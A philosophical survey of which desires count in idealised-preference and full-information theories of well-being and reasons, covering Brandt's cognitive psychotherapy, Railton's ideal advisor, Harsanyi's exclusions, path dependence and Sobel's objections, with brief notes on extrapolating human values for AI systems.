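# Which desires count in idealised-preference and extrapolation accounts of value

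## Why might only some desires give reasons?

The desire-fulfilment theory of well-being holds that a life goes well for a person to the extent that their desires come true, and a parallel view about action holds that people have reason to do whatever serves their desires. Few defenders of either view count every desire. Some desires rest on mistakes, some come from addiction, some are cruel, and some will be gone by next year. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) describes idealisation as the orthodox remedy. Idealisation replaces a person's actual desires with those they would have under better conditions, such as full information. People who design AI systems to act on human values have adopted versions of it.

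Any such remedy sorts desires into those that count and those that don't. It is much less clear whether a procedure can do this without anyone first deciding which desires matter, or whether its designers still make that decision, through the design rather than through a list of approved desires.

### What it is for a desire to give a reason

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, while a motivating reason is the consideration on which a person acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a sugar tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit is her motivating reason, but it gives her, as minister, no normative reason for the tax. The resulting fall in child obesity would be a normative reason, whether or not she cares about it.

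A desire can cause an action without giving a reason for it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off, though he does not want to hear anything. Quinn could not see how this state gives the man even a weak reason to turn on radios, including those he could reach without effort.

Ronnie likes to dance and hears that there will be dancing at a party. On a simple desire-based view, the dancing is a reason for him to go, and his desire to dance explains why. A desire like this is reason-giving, meaning that it counts in favour of doing what would satisfy it. Ronnie may still have stronger reasons to stay at home.

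Subjectivism is the view that a person's reasons, or what is good for the person, depend on that person's own desires or similar attitudes. Objectivism holds that they depend on features of things themselves, whether or not anyone desires those things. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and reasons*, made the same distinction for reasons between "desire-based" and "value-based" theories. Hybrid views allow both sources. Subjectivism is not egoism, because people also want things for others. On the most straightforward versions, as Chappell points out in *Parfit's Ethics*, desires are not themselves open to rational evaluation, so practical rationality consists in choosing effective means to whatever ends a person has. A subjectivist who wants to set some desires aside therefore cannot justify doing so just by saying that their objects are worthless.

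Desire theorists usually count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake, and exclude instrumental desires, which are desires for something as a means. Heathwood's example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there supports this restriction. She cancels the trip, the snow falls anyway, and it does her no good. But the restriction is open to doubt, because some instrumental desires do seem to count. A father wants to see top marks on his son's school report, perhaps only for what such marks lead to, and it still seems good for him when they arrive.

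### Three questions that look like one

What a person has reason to do, what is good for her, and what someone else should do on her behalf are separate questions, although a phrase like "what she really wants" can seem to answer all three.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, uses an example to separate what a person has reason to do from what is good for them. You and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You tell a white lie about being full and let your friend have it. The craving lasts all evening, but you would still make the same choice at any point. You did what you most wanted to do, and your wish to be generous may well have given you a reason to do it. Heathwood argues that the evening was still not the best one for you. A person can most want to do something that leaves them worse off in some way, and a theory of well-being that considers only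 the strongest preference counts that loss as a gain.

An argument about reasons can be applied to well-being, or the reverse, only with a premise that links the two. Quinn aimed his radio case at theories of reasons. Heathwood applies it to well-being by adding the premise that whatever benefits a person gives that person a reason. On that premise, if the man in the case has no reason to turn on radios, turning them on does not benefit him.

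Acting for someone else raises considerations that neither answer covers. Suppose a friend orders the pizza for you. Should the friend follow your generous wish or look after your stomach? An adviser may also be wrong about what you want, and may have duties to other people whom your wishes affect. When several people have a stake, someone must weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain why this is hard to do from preferences alone. Emily has one ranking of outcomes, Faruk has another, and nothing in the two rankings obviously fixes a common scale. A machine that acts for people raises all these problems, and its designers have to settle many of them beforehand.

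### Five cases against counting every desire

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix petrol with tonic and drink it, because he believes the petrol is gin. Williams found it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink it, even though his desire and his false belief together explain why he would, and even make the act rational relative to that belief. Williams concluded that a desire gives no reason for an act if the desire exists only because of a false belief, or if the person is wrong in thinking that the act would satisfy it. The man's desire to drink what is in the bottle exists only because he believes it is gin. His desire for gin doesn't have that flaw, but it gives him no reason to drink the petrol, because petrol won't satisfy it.

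The petrol case gives less support than it may seem to, because if we start from the desire for gin, we only have to correct a belief about the bottle, not discard a desire. Williams said that imprudent or deviant desires raise different issues. Heathwood's cherry pie case gives more reason to question the desire itself. Someone longs for a slice for its own sake, unaware that they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. This desire might be discounted on the grounds that it would vanish if the person knew about the allergy. Heathwood thinks a theory of actual desires can still account for the case, since the allergic reaction would frustrate so many of the person's other desires.

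Derek Parfit imagined injecting you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful, but going without it would soon become agony, and you have a lifetime's supply. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires over a life, the addiction makes your life much better, because you satisfy a strong desire every morning. Parfit thought this implausible. More knowledge wouldn't remove the desire, because it doesn't rest on a false belief. Parfit suggested that desire theorists appeal instead to "global" preferences, which are about one's life, or a part of it, as a whole, and most people would prefer a life without the drug.

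The sadist may be just as well informed. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (1995) complains that if we judge outcomes by satisfied preferences alone, we cannot tell the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging a sadist. A subjectivist can answer the three questions separately, accepting that cruelty gives the sadist some reason, and even that it does him some good, while denying that anybody else should help him get what he wants. That reply is consistent, but it leaves the awkward result that cruelty may be good for the sadist. Some desire theorists hope to avoid this result by supposing that nobody with full and vivid information would want to torture kittens. As Heathwood says, it is hard to see why information must always have that effect. Critics suspect that these theorists tacitly assume a procedure that removes desires for things it is not good to get.

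People sometimes stop wanting an education, a job or a freedom that others deny them, much as Aesop's fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. If only actual desires count, the denial is no loss to these people, because they no longer want the thing, even though the denial is why they stopped wanting it. Discarding desires cannot correct this, because the problem is a missing desire, which a corrective rule has to add back. Nobody can identify the problem from a person's current desires alone, because a Stoic who deliberately trains herself to want little may end up with the same desires as someone worn down by deprivation, differing only in how she came to have them.

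The last case involves no defect. A farm worker prefers living in the country, but after two years in the city she would prefer living there. If her preference changes because she learns what city life is like, that gives the later preference extra support. But it may change because she gets used to wherever she lives. In that case, returning to the farm would reverse her preference again, and she would come to approve of whichever move she had made.

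### Three rules

One response to these cases is to count actual desires and explain that foolish or compulsive acts turn out badly because they frustrate the person's other desires. Heathwood leans this way, but he restricts what he means by a desire in an important way. Another response is to count idealised desires, those that would survive or appear under specified better conditions. Full-information accounts are the best-known version. A future-self criterion uses the desires the person will have at a specified later time, on the grounds that she will then know how things turned out.

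None of the three views handles every case without help. If actual desires count, the fox has no reason to get the grapes, because he no longer wants them. Appealing to idealised desires easily rules out the desire for petrol, but it rules out the sadist's desire only if being better informed would stop him wanting to be cruel. The future self's desires seem a sensible guide for the farm worker who learns, but a terrible one for the addict, who will want the drug tomorrow morning because of today's injection.

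A subjectivist can accept a procedure that sorts desires, but not one whose design depends on already knowing which desires should count. This limits which conditions she can add to get the right results. For theories of well-being, Greaves and Lederman say that the conditions of information and rationality must not include any that only a prior claim about what is objectively better or worse for the person could justify. If the procedure rejects a life spent counting blades of grass because such a life is worthless, that judgement, rather than the person's preferences, determines the result.

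### Where selection can occur

A selection, in this report, is any step that determines, openly or not, which desires count. It can happen when someone decides which attitudes enter the procedure, when the procedure changes those attitudes, and when someone decides whose resulting desires settle the matter, and as of what time.

Which desires count depends first on what "desire" means. Parfit used the word for any state of being motivated, which includes the radio man's disposition. Heathwood would count only what genuinely attracts a person, which excludes it. Williams's starting set includes loyalties, emotional patterns and long-term projects as well as wants. Philosophers have also proposed counting only desires about oneself, non-moral desires, second-order desires (desires about which desires to have or to act on), or desires about one's life as a whole. Each restriction excludes something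 its proponent wanted to keep. For instance, counting only desires about oneself deals with the pizza case, but it also implies that a devoted fan gains nothing when the team wins.

The proposed corrections to desires vary at least as much. *Reasons for Action* (2008), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on whether reasons depend on motivation, lists conditions ranging from the absence of false beliefs, through vivid awareness, a course of "cognitive psychotherapy" and faultless deliberation, to practical rationality and ideal virtue. The earlier conditions look factual, but applying them requires deciding which facts are relevant and how vividly to present them. Ideal virtue requires a view about what is worth wanting. If "rational" means "moved by all the reasons one has", the test is empty, because one must know the reasons before applying it.

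Suppose full information would give you a taste for caviar, which you now dislike. Serving you caviar tonight would still not benefit you. Some theorists therefore ask what your informed self would want for your uninformed self. The timing of a desire also matters. Parfit took subjectivism to allow reasons only from desires a person has now, or would have now after informed deliberation. He objected that someone with no such desire to avoid agony next week would then have no reason to avoid it. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, replies that subjectivists can account for that reason and that Parfit defines their view surprisingly narrowly. They disagree partly about whether a future dislike can give someone a reason now, which information about the future cannot settle by itself.

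Which desires an account starts from would hardly matter if correction led everyone to the same desires. Michael Smith, who defends an idealising theory of reasons, is optimistic that it would. He thinks that people who had full information and had resolved the conflicts among their own desires would converge on one set, whatever they wanted at first. Richard Joyce accepts Smith's account of what reasons are but denies that people would converge, because he thinks a person's final desires depend on their initial ones. If Joyce is right, two people can go through the same correction without error and end up wanting incompatible things, and an account of value then has to say whether both sets of desires count.

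## How do full-information tests sort desires?

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces full-information accounts partly to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. On that test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option is better for her, whatever other features the two have.

Each of the best-known full-information tests needs more than facts and logic, which look like neutral correctives because they are the same for everyone. It must also specify such things as the person's state of mind, or what she has to decide once she knows the facts. David Enoch doubts that subjectivists have any good reason to correct desires at all.

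### Foresight, life plans and sound deliberation

Henry Sidgwick considered an early full-information test in *Methods of Ethics* (1874). He left out desires that a person would not act on, since she may desire a result but think it imprudent to pursue. Her "good on the whole" might then be what she would want and pursue if she could foresee all the consequences of pursuing it and adequately imagine them when she chose. Sidgwick thought this was insufficient because some ways of living change what people want, so a man may live like a contented pig until he dies and never regret it. Sidgwick therefore extended the foresight to every course of action open to the man, and specified that the man should judge them by the desires he has now.

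The extra foresight in Sidgwick's definition only adds facts. The requirement to imagine consequences "adequately" is less clear, because the definition contains no measure of how fully a person must imagine a consequence before her reaction counts. The choice of present desires isn't neutral, because Sidgwick already thought the pig's life was the worse one and revised the definition so that the pig's contentment would not settle the matter. He did not adopt the revised definition as his final account, because he thought that the idea of a person's good includes a dictate of reason, which a forecast of her desires leaves out.

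John Rawls applied the idea to plans for a whole life in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to a LessWrong forum post by crazy88 and a co-author, Rawls identified a person's good with the plan she would choose after carefully considering, in light of the relevant facts, what carrying out each plan would be like. Rawls called this reflection deliberative rationality. It adds facts and removes errors of reasoning, but it also requires choosing between desires. A desire that survives full information may still be set aside because it fits badly into the best plan, and Rawls ranked plans by how well they realise the person's more fundamental desires.

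Suppose a woman wants both a life at sea and a life at home with her children. She can learn from the facts what each would be like, but not which desire is more fundamental. Judging by how strongly she feels each desire might give her a different answer from judging by how much else in her life depends on it. Rawls did not use the procedure to exclude pursuits he thought pointless. He accepted that if a clever man enjoys only counting blades of grass, then counting grass is that man's good.

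Williams, who denied that the man in his example has a reason to drink petrol, started from everything that already motivates a person and asked whether sound deliberation would lead from there to the act. He did not require the person to be fully informed. Deliberation in his sense includes finding means to ends, fitting projects together in time, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what would satisfy a vague wish for an entertaining evening. It also includes imagination, which can destroy a desire by giving the person a concrete sense of what fulfilling it would involve, or create a new one.

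Correcting a false belief about what is in a bottle is as neutral as any step in idealising someone's desires. Imagination is harder to regulate, and Williams saw no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. Two people might agree on every fact about a man who gives up his job to enter a monastery and still disagree about whether he reached that decision by deliberation.

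### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt gave the most detailed explanation of how facts could remove a desire. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person confronts a desire by repeatedly picturing the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt borrowed from real therapies only the parts that confront patients with facts and logic. Brandt excluded the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because each could bring in somebody's values.

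Brandt calls a desire irrational if it would not survive this process, and rational otherwise. In the wording that Murphy (1999) quotes, rational desires include those that the process would produce.

The mechanism is conditioning. In a later essay for the collection *Preferences*, edited by Fehige and Wessels (1998), Brandt says psychologists agree that people want a kind of event more if it has gone together with pleasant events in the past. Suppose a boy's parents beamed at him whenever he talked about becoming a surgeon, and at thirty he still wants to be one. Brandt's process would go roughly like this:

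1. The man sets aside everything that surgery might lead to, such as money, and checks that he still wants to be a surgeon. If he does, the desire is intrinsic, which is the kind Brandt wanted to test.
2. He collects the relevant facts. He finds out what surgeons do all day, and he notices that the warmth he remembers came from his parents and not from surgery.
3. At a moment when the idea attracts him, he pictures these facts as vividly as he can. He does this again and again, because acknowledging them once would probably leave the old association untouched.
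4. Each time, he thinks of surgery without getting the old reward, and often with the duller parts of the job in mind. The association weakens, as a conditioned response does when the reward stops coming. Psychologists call this extinction.
5. If the desire disappears, it was irrational. If it persists, perhaps because he would enjoy the work, it is rational.

These facts act on the wish to be a surgeon as causes, without contradicting it, much as repeated harmless contact with dogs wears down a fear of them. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Adrian Piper objects that Brandt confuses this kind of conditioning with rational deliberation, and so ends up distinguishing psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. Brandt could partly accept this, since he meant his definition to reform ordinary talk of what is good, not to report it. But he would still have to explain why a desire that the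 treatment would remove should count for less.

Brandt wanted desires to undergo "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). On his test, according to Velleman (1988), the person must consider "all available relevant information". Brandt counted information as available if the science of the day, publicly accessible evidence or logic supports it, and as relevant if thinking about it would change how much the person wants the thing. Relevance therefore depends on how a particular person happens to react, while availability depends on the state of knowledge and not on anyone's values.

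### The alcoholic and the diner

Some desires are so well established that learning the facts would not change them. Brandt acknowledged, in a remark Sennett quotes, that desires learned firmly at an early age may resist extinction and so qualify as rational. Sennett adds the examples of an alcoholic who cannot control his drinking even after losing his family, job and friends, and a compulsive eater who is fully aware of the dangers. Both cravings pass the test. A defender might reply that neither person really appreciates the facts, but Sennett calls this speculation at best and question-begging at worst. Parfit's addict, whose morning craving rests on no false belief, could also pass.

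Sennett suggests that three categories might be more intuitive than Brandt's two. Desires that the process alters would be irrational, those that it creates or strengthens would be rational, and those that it does not affect would be non-rational. Brandt would then no longer have to call the alcoholic's craving rational. But he would also have to stop calling many ordinary desires rational, such as an old love of the sea that no fact would strengthen or weaken.

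The process can also remove desires that have nothing wrong with them. Allan Gibbard describes a person who would lose a harmless appetite for dinner if he vividly and repeatedly pictured digestion. He may already know what happens to food inside the body, and he makes no mistake in wanting to eat. Under Brandt's definitions, however, the details of digestion are relevant and the appetite is irrational, because picturing those details would remove it.

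Brandt could reply that the diner's hunger would presumably return whatever he pictured. His 1998 essay treats hunger and thirst separately because chemical imbalances in the body determine them. But this reply does not cover the diner's fondness for a particular dish or for eating in company. Brandt could also say that dinner is not an "appropriate time" to think about intestines. This sounds right, but the obvious explanation is that the thought would spoil something good, and Brandt cannot appeal to that without deciding beforehand that the appetite should survive the test.

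The same essay ties the criticism of a preference to the way it came about. Reflection on facts can change a preference, Brandt writes, when the person sees that it results from one of seven defects:

- inadequate representation of the facts
- a temporary motivational state
- generalisation from abnormal cases
- overlooking unpleasant facts about the object
- failure to make discriminations
- suggestions by teachers
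- false or unjustified beliefs

This fits the would-be surgeon's case, if parents can stand in for teachers. It fits the diner's less well, because a critic could accuse him of overlooking unpleasant facts about food. The list has no matching entry for overlooking pleasant facts, unless that counts as inadequate representation. Applying words such as "abnormal" and "inadequate" also requires a standard beyond facts and logic.

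The alcoholic and the diner get these results because Brandt's process measures how strongly facts affect a particular person. As Sennett complains, it doesn't measure how she should respond to them. A subjectivist can't easily add a standard for how she should respond. If the alcoholic ought to lose his craving when he pictures his ruined life, that seems to be because the ruined life matters more than the drink. But the process was supposed to establish what matters to him without assuming it.

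### From the informed self's wants to its advice

Information changes what a person needs as well as what she thinks. In an example from crazy88 and a co-author, someone who wants to go to a film may benefit from looking up the session times, but a fully informed version of her already knows them and has no desire to look them up. If the informed self's own desires determined what was valuable for the filmgoer, looking up the times would have no value for her.

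In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) avoids this result by turning the informed self into an adviser. He imagines an improved version of an actual person, A. This improved version, A+, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full knowledge of his own body, mind, circumstances and history, and flawless reasoning about means to ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. A+ wants no more information for himself, because he already has it all, but he might still want to want it if he were back in A's place. The same step deals with the case of the caviar that only an informed palate would enjoy. Rosati (1995) calls the accounts of Sidgwick, Rawls, Brandt and Railton "Ideal Advisor" accounts, though Sidgwick's formula has no separate step of giving advice.

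Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which he cannot tell from how he feels, and milk would make things worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help. Knowing all this, he might want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead of milk. The test depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, regardless of what he would like to drink himself.

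Railton holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his constitution and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. The same facts explain the recommendation. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that Railton can achieve all the goals of his analysis while holding that natural facts independent of anyone's opinion constitute a person's good.

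Knowledge and means-end reasoning are arguably neutral requirements. The adviser's attitude to the person he advises is harder to justify as neutral. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an informed adviser who wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self. We would conclude that the adviser has a perverse desire to see his actual self suffer, not that hard work is good for his actual self. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because being benevolent towards someone means intending to promote his well-being, which the account is supposed to define. Shemmer thinks it equally circular to have the adviser leave out whatever the actual person would not enjoy.

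Railton's account has some protection against the perverse adviser, because A+ has to consider what he would want if he were in A's position. If he wished suffering on A, he would be wishing it on himself. But A+ must bring some concerns to that choice, and Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside the desires of his improved condition. Railton treats this as a measurement problem, like the way asking people about their preferences can change them.

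Shemmer seeks a better solution in the idea of reasonable advice. Suppose the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require, and now wants his actual self to convert too. It would be unreasonable for the actual self to follow him. Shemmer argues that, on the most defensible reading of Railton, the informed self acts as an adviser who may not base recommendations on changes in his own desires that he cannot publicly justify. This clearly defines the adviser's role without making him benevolent, but Shemmer finds that the resulting notion of a person's good conflicts with the ordinary one.

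Railton also has to assume that A+ would have definite desires. We can often tell how a single new fact would change what someone wants. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A long series of such changes might lead to A+, provided that their order doesn't affect the result, which Railton admits is a big "if". Sobel and Rosati also doubt that one self could grasp every life it would have to compare.

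### Informed cruelty

John Harsanyi combined most of these conditions in one definition. In an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences. True preferences are those she would have if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the "state of mind most conducive to rational choice". The definition removes the effects of factual error, careless logic and strong emotions that, at the moment, greatly hinder rational choice. Harsanyi wanted a person's own preferences to remain the final test of what is good for her, a principle he called preference autonomy.

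The condition about state of mind is harder to defend as neutral than the conditions about facts and logic. Rage can make a man misjudge his chances of winning a fight, and we can call that a handicap without a theory of value. But a grieving widow who turns down a promotion may be too upset to think, or she may have understood for the first time how little she cares about her career. Harsanyi would need some view of what she ought to notice before he could say which state of mind is better for choosing.

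Harsanyi excludes "clearly antisocial" preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from social utility, the sum that people should maximise under utilitarian morality. He excludes them even when they are true preferences, so he does not rely on information and calm to eliminate cruelty. He argues that utilitarian obligations rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi still counts the sadist as a member of the moral community, but excludes the hostile part of his personality.

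Harsanyi selects preferences by their content, so a sadistic preference would stay excluded however clearly the sadist thought. The exclusion is easier to defend because it concerns only what people owe one another, not what is good for the sadist.

Harsanyi still needs to draw a boundary between legitimate and illegitimate interests. He cites the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who made this distinction but offered no clear criterion, and says that a satisfactory theory of the distinction would be a major step forward. Harsanyi's own list of preferences to exclude shows the difficulty, because it includes resentment alongside sadism. Many people would think that a worker's resentment of an employer who cheated her deserves consideration.

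Railton includes repulsive interests in his account of what is good for a person, and would criticise a cruel desire as morally bad rather than exclude it. He writes that some people might be put together so that unappetising things are essential to their flourishing, and he thinks it wishful to rule this out by definition.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith says that what a person has reason to do is what a fully rational version of her would want her to do in her actual circumstances. Like Railton, he treats this version as an adviser. In one example, a squash player who has just lost badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. A fully rational version of him, free of rage, would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the actual player to keep his distance.

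Smith's fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes making her desires more coherent and unified, so she may acquire a general desire that makes sense of several particular ones and drop desires that don't fit. Smith also requires convergence, meaning that her desires give reasons only if all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances. Tastes need not converge, because Smith counts them among the circumstances. Everyone can agree that a person who likes wine should go to the wine bar and a person who likes beer should go to the pub.

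A sadist who feels occasional pangs of sympathy could make his desires more coherent by losing the sympathy, so Smith needs some argument that rational reflection would lead him towards sympathy instead. Smith also has to decide which desires count as tastes, and so as part of a person's circumstances, like a liking for beer. If a love of solitude counts, all the advisers can respect it without sharing it. But they can also all agree that a vengeful man should have his revenge if a love of revenge is just another taste.

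## Can one informed self judge all of a person's possible lives?

A full-information test settles what is good for someone only if there is a definite fact about what she would want if she knew everything relevant. For small choices, there usually is. Williams's gin drinker would not drink the petrol he mistook for gin, whether he learned what it was from the label, the smell or a friend. Choices about how to live are harder, because learning what several very different lives are like may change a person so much that what she ends up wanting depends on how she learned it.

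### The same facts in different media

In *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988), Velleman argued against Brandt that "full information" does not fix a single set of desires. Brandt's test requires a person to picture the relevant facts vividly. But people can represent the same facts in different media, such as words or mental images, and the medium affects how much a fact moves them. A person could therefore end up with different desires depending on how she represented the same facts.

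Suppose a woman wants to buy a motorcycle. She can read how many riders die per million miles travelled, or watch a film of one of those deaths. The film may end her desire even if the statistic doesn't. Brandt could ask her to do both, since the film contains details that the death rate leaves out. He would then have to say how long she should watch, and whether she should also see a film of an empty coast road on a summer morning. Requiring the most vivid medium wouldn't help, because the test would then favour fears that people can visualise. A fatal crash is much easier to picture than a slightly raised risk of heart disease. Presenting each fact in whatever way gives it its proper influence on her would require already knowing how much the fact ought to matter.

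### Two books in either order

The order in which someone learns facts can matter as much as the medium. Nadia is undecided between entering a convent and training as a surgeon, and she plans to read an honest memoir by a nun and another by a surgeon. Positive numbers measure how strongly she prefers the convent, negative numbers measure how strongly she prefers surgery, and she starts at 0. Whichever memoir she reads first moves her 3 points towards the life it describes. She then reads the other less sympathetically, so it moves her back only 1 point.

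| Order of reading | After one book | After both books |
|---|---|---|
| Nun's memoir, then surgeon's | +3 | +2 |
| Surgeon's memoir, then nun's | −3 | −2 |

Nadia learns the same facts whichever memoir she reads first, and she makes no mistake in either case. But she ends up wanting to be a nun if she starts with the nun's memoir and a surgeon if she starts with the surgeon's. Philosophers call this path dependence. It arises because a book's effect depends on what the reader already cares about. If each memoir always moved her 3 points toward its author's way of life, she would end at 0 in either order.

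A theorist who defines Nadia's good as whatever she would want after reading both books has therefore not yet said what her good is, because he hasn't specified the order in which she reads them. If he knows how the books affect her, choosing an order amounts to choosing between her two possible desires. Tossing a coin would prevent his own preferences from deciding the order, but chance would then decide which desire counts. He could average the two results, which gives 0, although neither informed version of Nadia is indifferent. Or he could count only the desires she would have in both orders. For example, she might want to leave her present job in advertising whichever memoir she read first.

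Counting only the desires that survive every order looks the most promising for a subjectivist, because she can state the rule without mentioning convents or hospitals. But the rule discards any desire that a person would have acquired by one route and not by another, including much of what people care about most. A man who loves his wife might have loved someone else if he had met that person first. The rule is also hard to apply, because even ten books can be read in 3,628,800 different orders.

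### Why reading about a life may not be enough

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable, largely because of what an informed self would have to go through to know what each possible life is like. The LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*, by gwern, lays out the possibilities Sobel considers. The informed self judges a life either from outside or by living it. If she lives many lives, she either remembers the earlier ones or forgets them.

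Sobel thinks a person cannot judge some lives from the outside, because some things can be learned only by having certain experiences. For example, a man without children can read that parents worry a great deal and that most are glad to be parents. If Sobel is right, the man still does not know what it would be like for him to love a particular child, so he cannot tell how much he would want it.

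One commenter on gwern's post compared this to the case of Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. Philosophers disagree about whether she would learn anything when she first saw red. Anton Tupa, whose doctoral thesis gwern summarises, argues that a judge could assess a life flawlessly without adopting its viewpoint, because he doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. A full-information theorist can't easily use this reply. On her account, information matters through its effect on what a person wants, and having an experience often changes a person's desires more than any description does.

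The informed self could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but her memories would distort her experience of some of the later ones. Someone who remembers forty years in big cities cannot find out what it is like to be a shepherd who has never left his valley and does not miss what he has never seen. The order of the lives would matter too, as the order of the memoirs did for Nadia.

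Sobel's amnesia model is meant to avoid both problems. The informed self lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and so on through every life open to the person. At the end all her memories return at once, and she says which life she prefers.

### Sobel's four objections

One of Sobel's objections applies with or without amnesia. A person's outlook changes over the years, so an informed version of her at twenty may give different advice from an informed version of her at sixty. Picking one of them looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh one self's view against another's. Information alone does not obviously remove the difference between a young woman's priorities and an old one's, so a theorist who claims that all the informed selves would agree needs an argument for it.

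Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has proposed that an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more, replied to Sobel in a comment on the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He denied that there could be too many voices, since there are only as many as the available hardware can model, and he favoured letting them vote in a kind of parliament. The parliament's designers would still have to decide which versions of the person to include.

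Two of the objections concern the amnesia. When the memories return, the informed self recalls the shepherd's life as someone who also remembers being a banker and a concert pianist. Her outlook may be so unlike the shepherd's that she can no longer appreciate what he valued. She could instead rely on the verdict she reached while living each life, but she reached each verdict with no memory of the other lives. Sobel also suggests that the process might drive her insane. A theorist can stipulate that she stays sane, but an informed self who could withstand so many lifetimes might be too unlike the actual person to set the standard for that person's good.

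Gwern dismisses the worry about insanity as anthropomorphism, because what would overwhelm a human need not overwhelm an ideal judge. Yudkowsky likewise thinks the amnesia is unnecessary, because a model of someone's values can survey many lives without forgetting any. These replies work better for a machine that estimates what a person values than for a theory in which a version of that person determines what is good for her.

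Yudkowsky found the effects of order harder to handle. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, and he did not want that foreseeable craving to count as a reason to give him the drug. He suggested judging future experiences by his current values, including his current views about having new desires satisfied. He conceded that this mostly relocates Sobel's problem. His proposal also lets the present self decide which later desires count, as Sidgwick did when he judged the contented pig's life by present desires.

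Sobel's remaining objection is that the informed self might judge the ordinary self better off dead. After lives of far greater understanding, she may look back on her old existence as we might look on life after a severe brain injury, and prefer death to going back. This would be terrible advice for somebody whose life is going reasonably well. The informed self would be judging that life against what she has lost, but the actual person has lost nothing. Sobel says, in a passage Murphy quotes, that the limitations idealisation removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do.

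Yudkowsky attributes this objection to people's tendency to judge changes relative to their current position, typically feeling a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. Experimenters can exploit these reactions to lead people into circular preferences, so he would convert the reactions into a consistent ranking of outcomes. The informed self would then no longer see the ordinary life as a loss. This repair is reasonable for laboratory bets, but a widow who would refuse twice the market price for her house may simply be attached to it, and a designer who removes her reluctance to lose it has decided that the attachment does not count.

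### Appreciating a life and speaking for a person

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices such as whether to lead a religious or a secular life, or to go into the arts or business. Whichever life someone chooses, she will come to value some of what it contains, so she has to compare the loves and hates of the different people she might become.

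Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, explains why choosing between lives differs from choosing between flavours of ice cream. Your tastes will be the same whether you eat the liquorice or the peach. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness also means choosing whether to develop or stifle certain sensibilities. Fully appreciating either life normally requires being a certain sort of person to start with. Rosati thinks an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

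Rosati also doubts that such an adviser, if she existed, would have any authority over the actual person. For example, a man may freely point out his friends' failings. To grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, his adviser needs empathy that he lacks, and that empathy may lead her to want him to stop. It is unclear why her wish should matter to him. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself would. Together, the two arguments imply that an adviser who stays close to the actual person cannot appreciate lives that are foreign to him, while one who changes enough to appreciate them may lose her claim to speak for him.

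Rosati is less sure of the point about authority than this suggests. According to Shemmer, Rosati allows that the adviser need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the adviser's standpoint addresses the concerns that made the actual person want a wider view. But she adds that becoming fully informed would change someone's character so much that it might introduce traits we would find repugnant.

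Rosati's argument about authority relies on internalism about a person's good, roughly the view that nothing can be good for someone who cannot care about it. Sarch (2010) rejects all five of the arguments he examines from Rosati for this view. If he is right, the blunt man's indifference does not show that empathy would do him no good. Subjectivists will hesitate to use this reply, since they want a person's good to depend on that person's own concerns.

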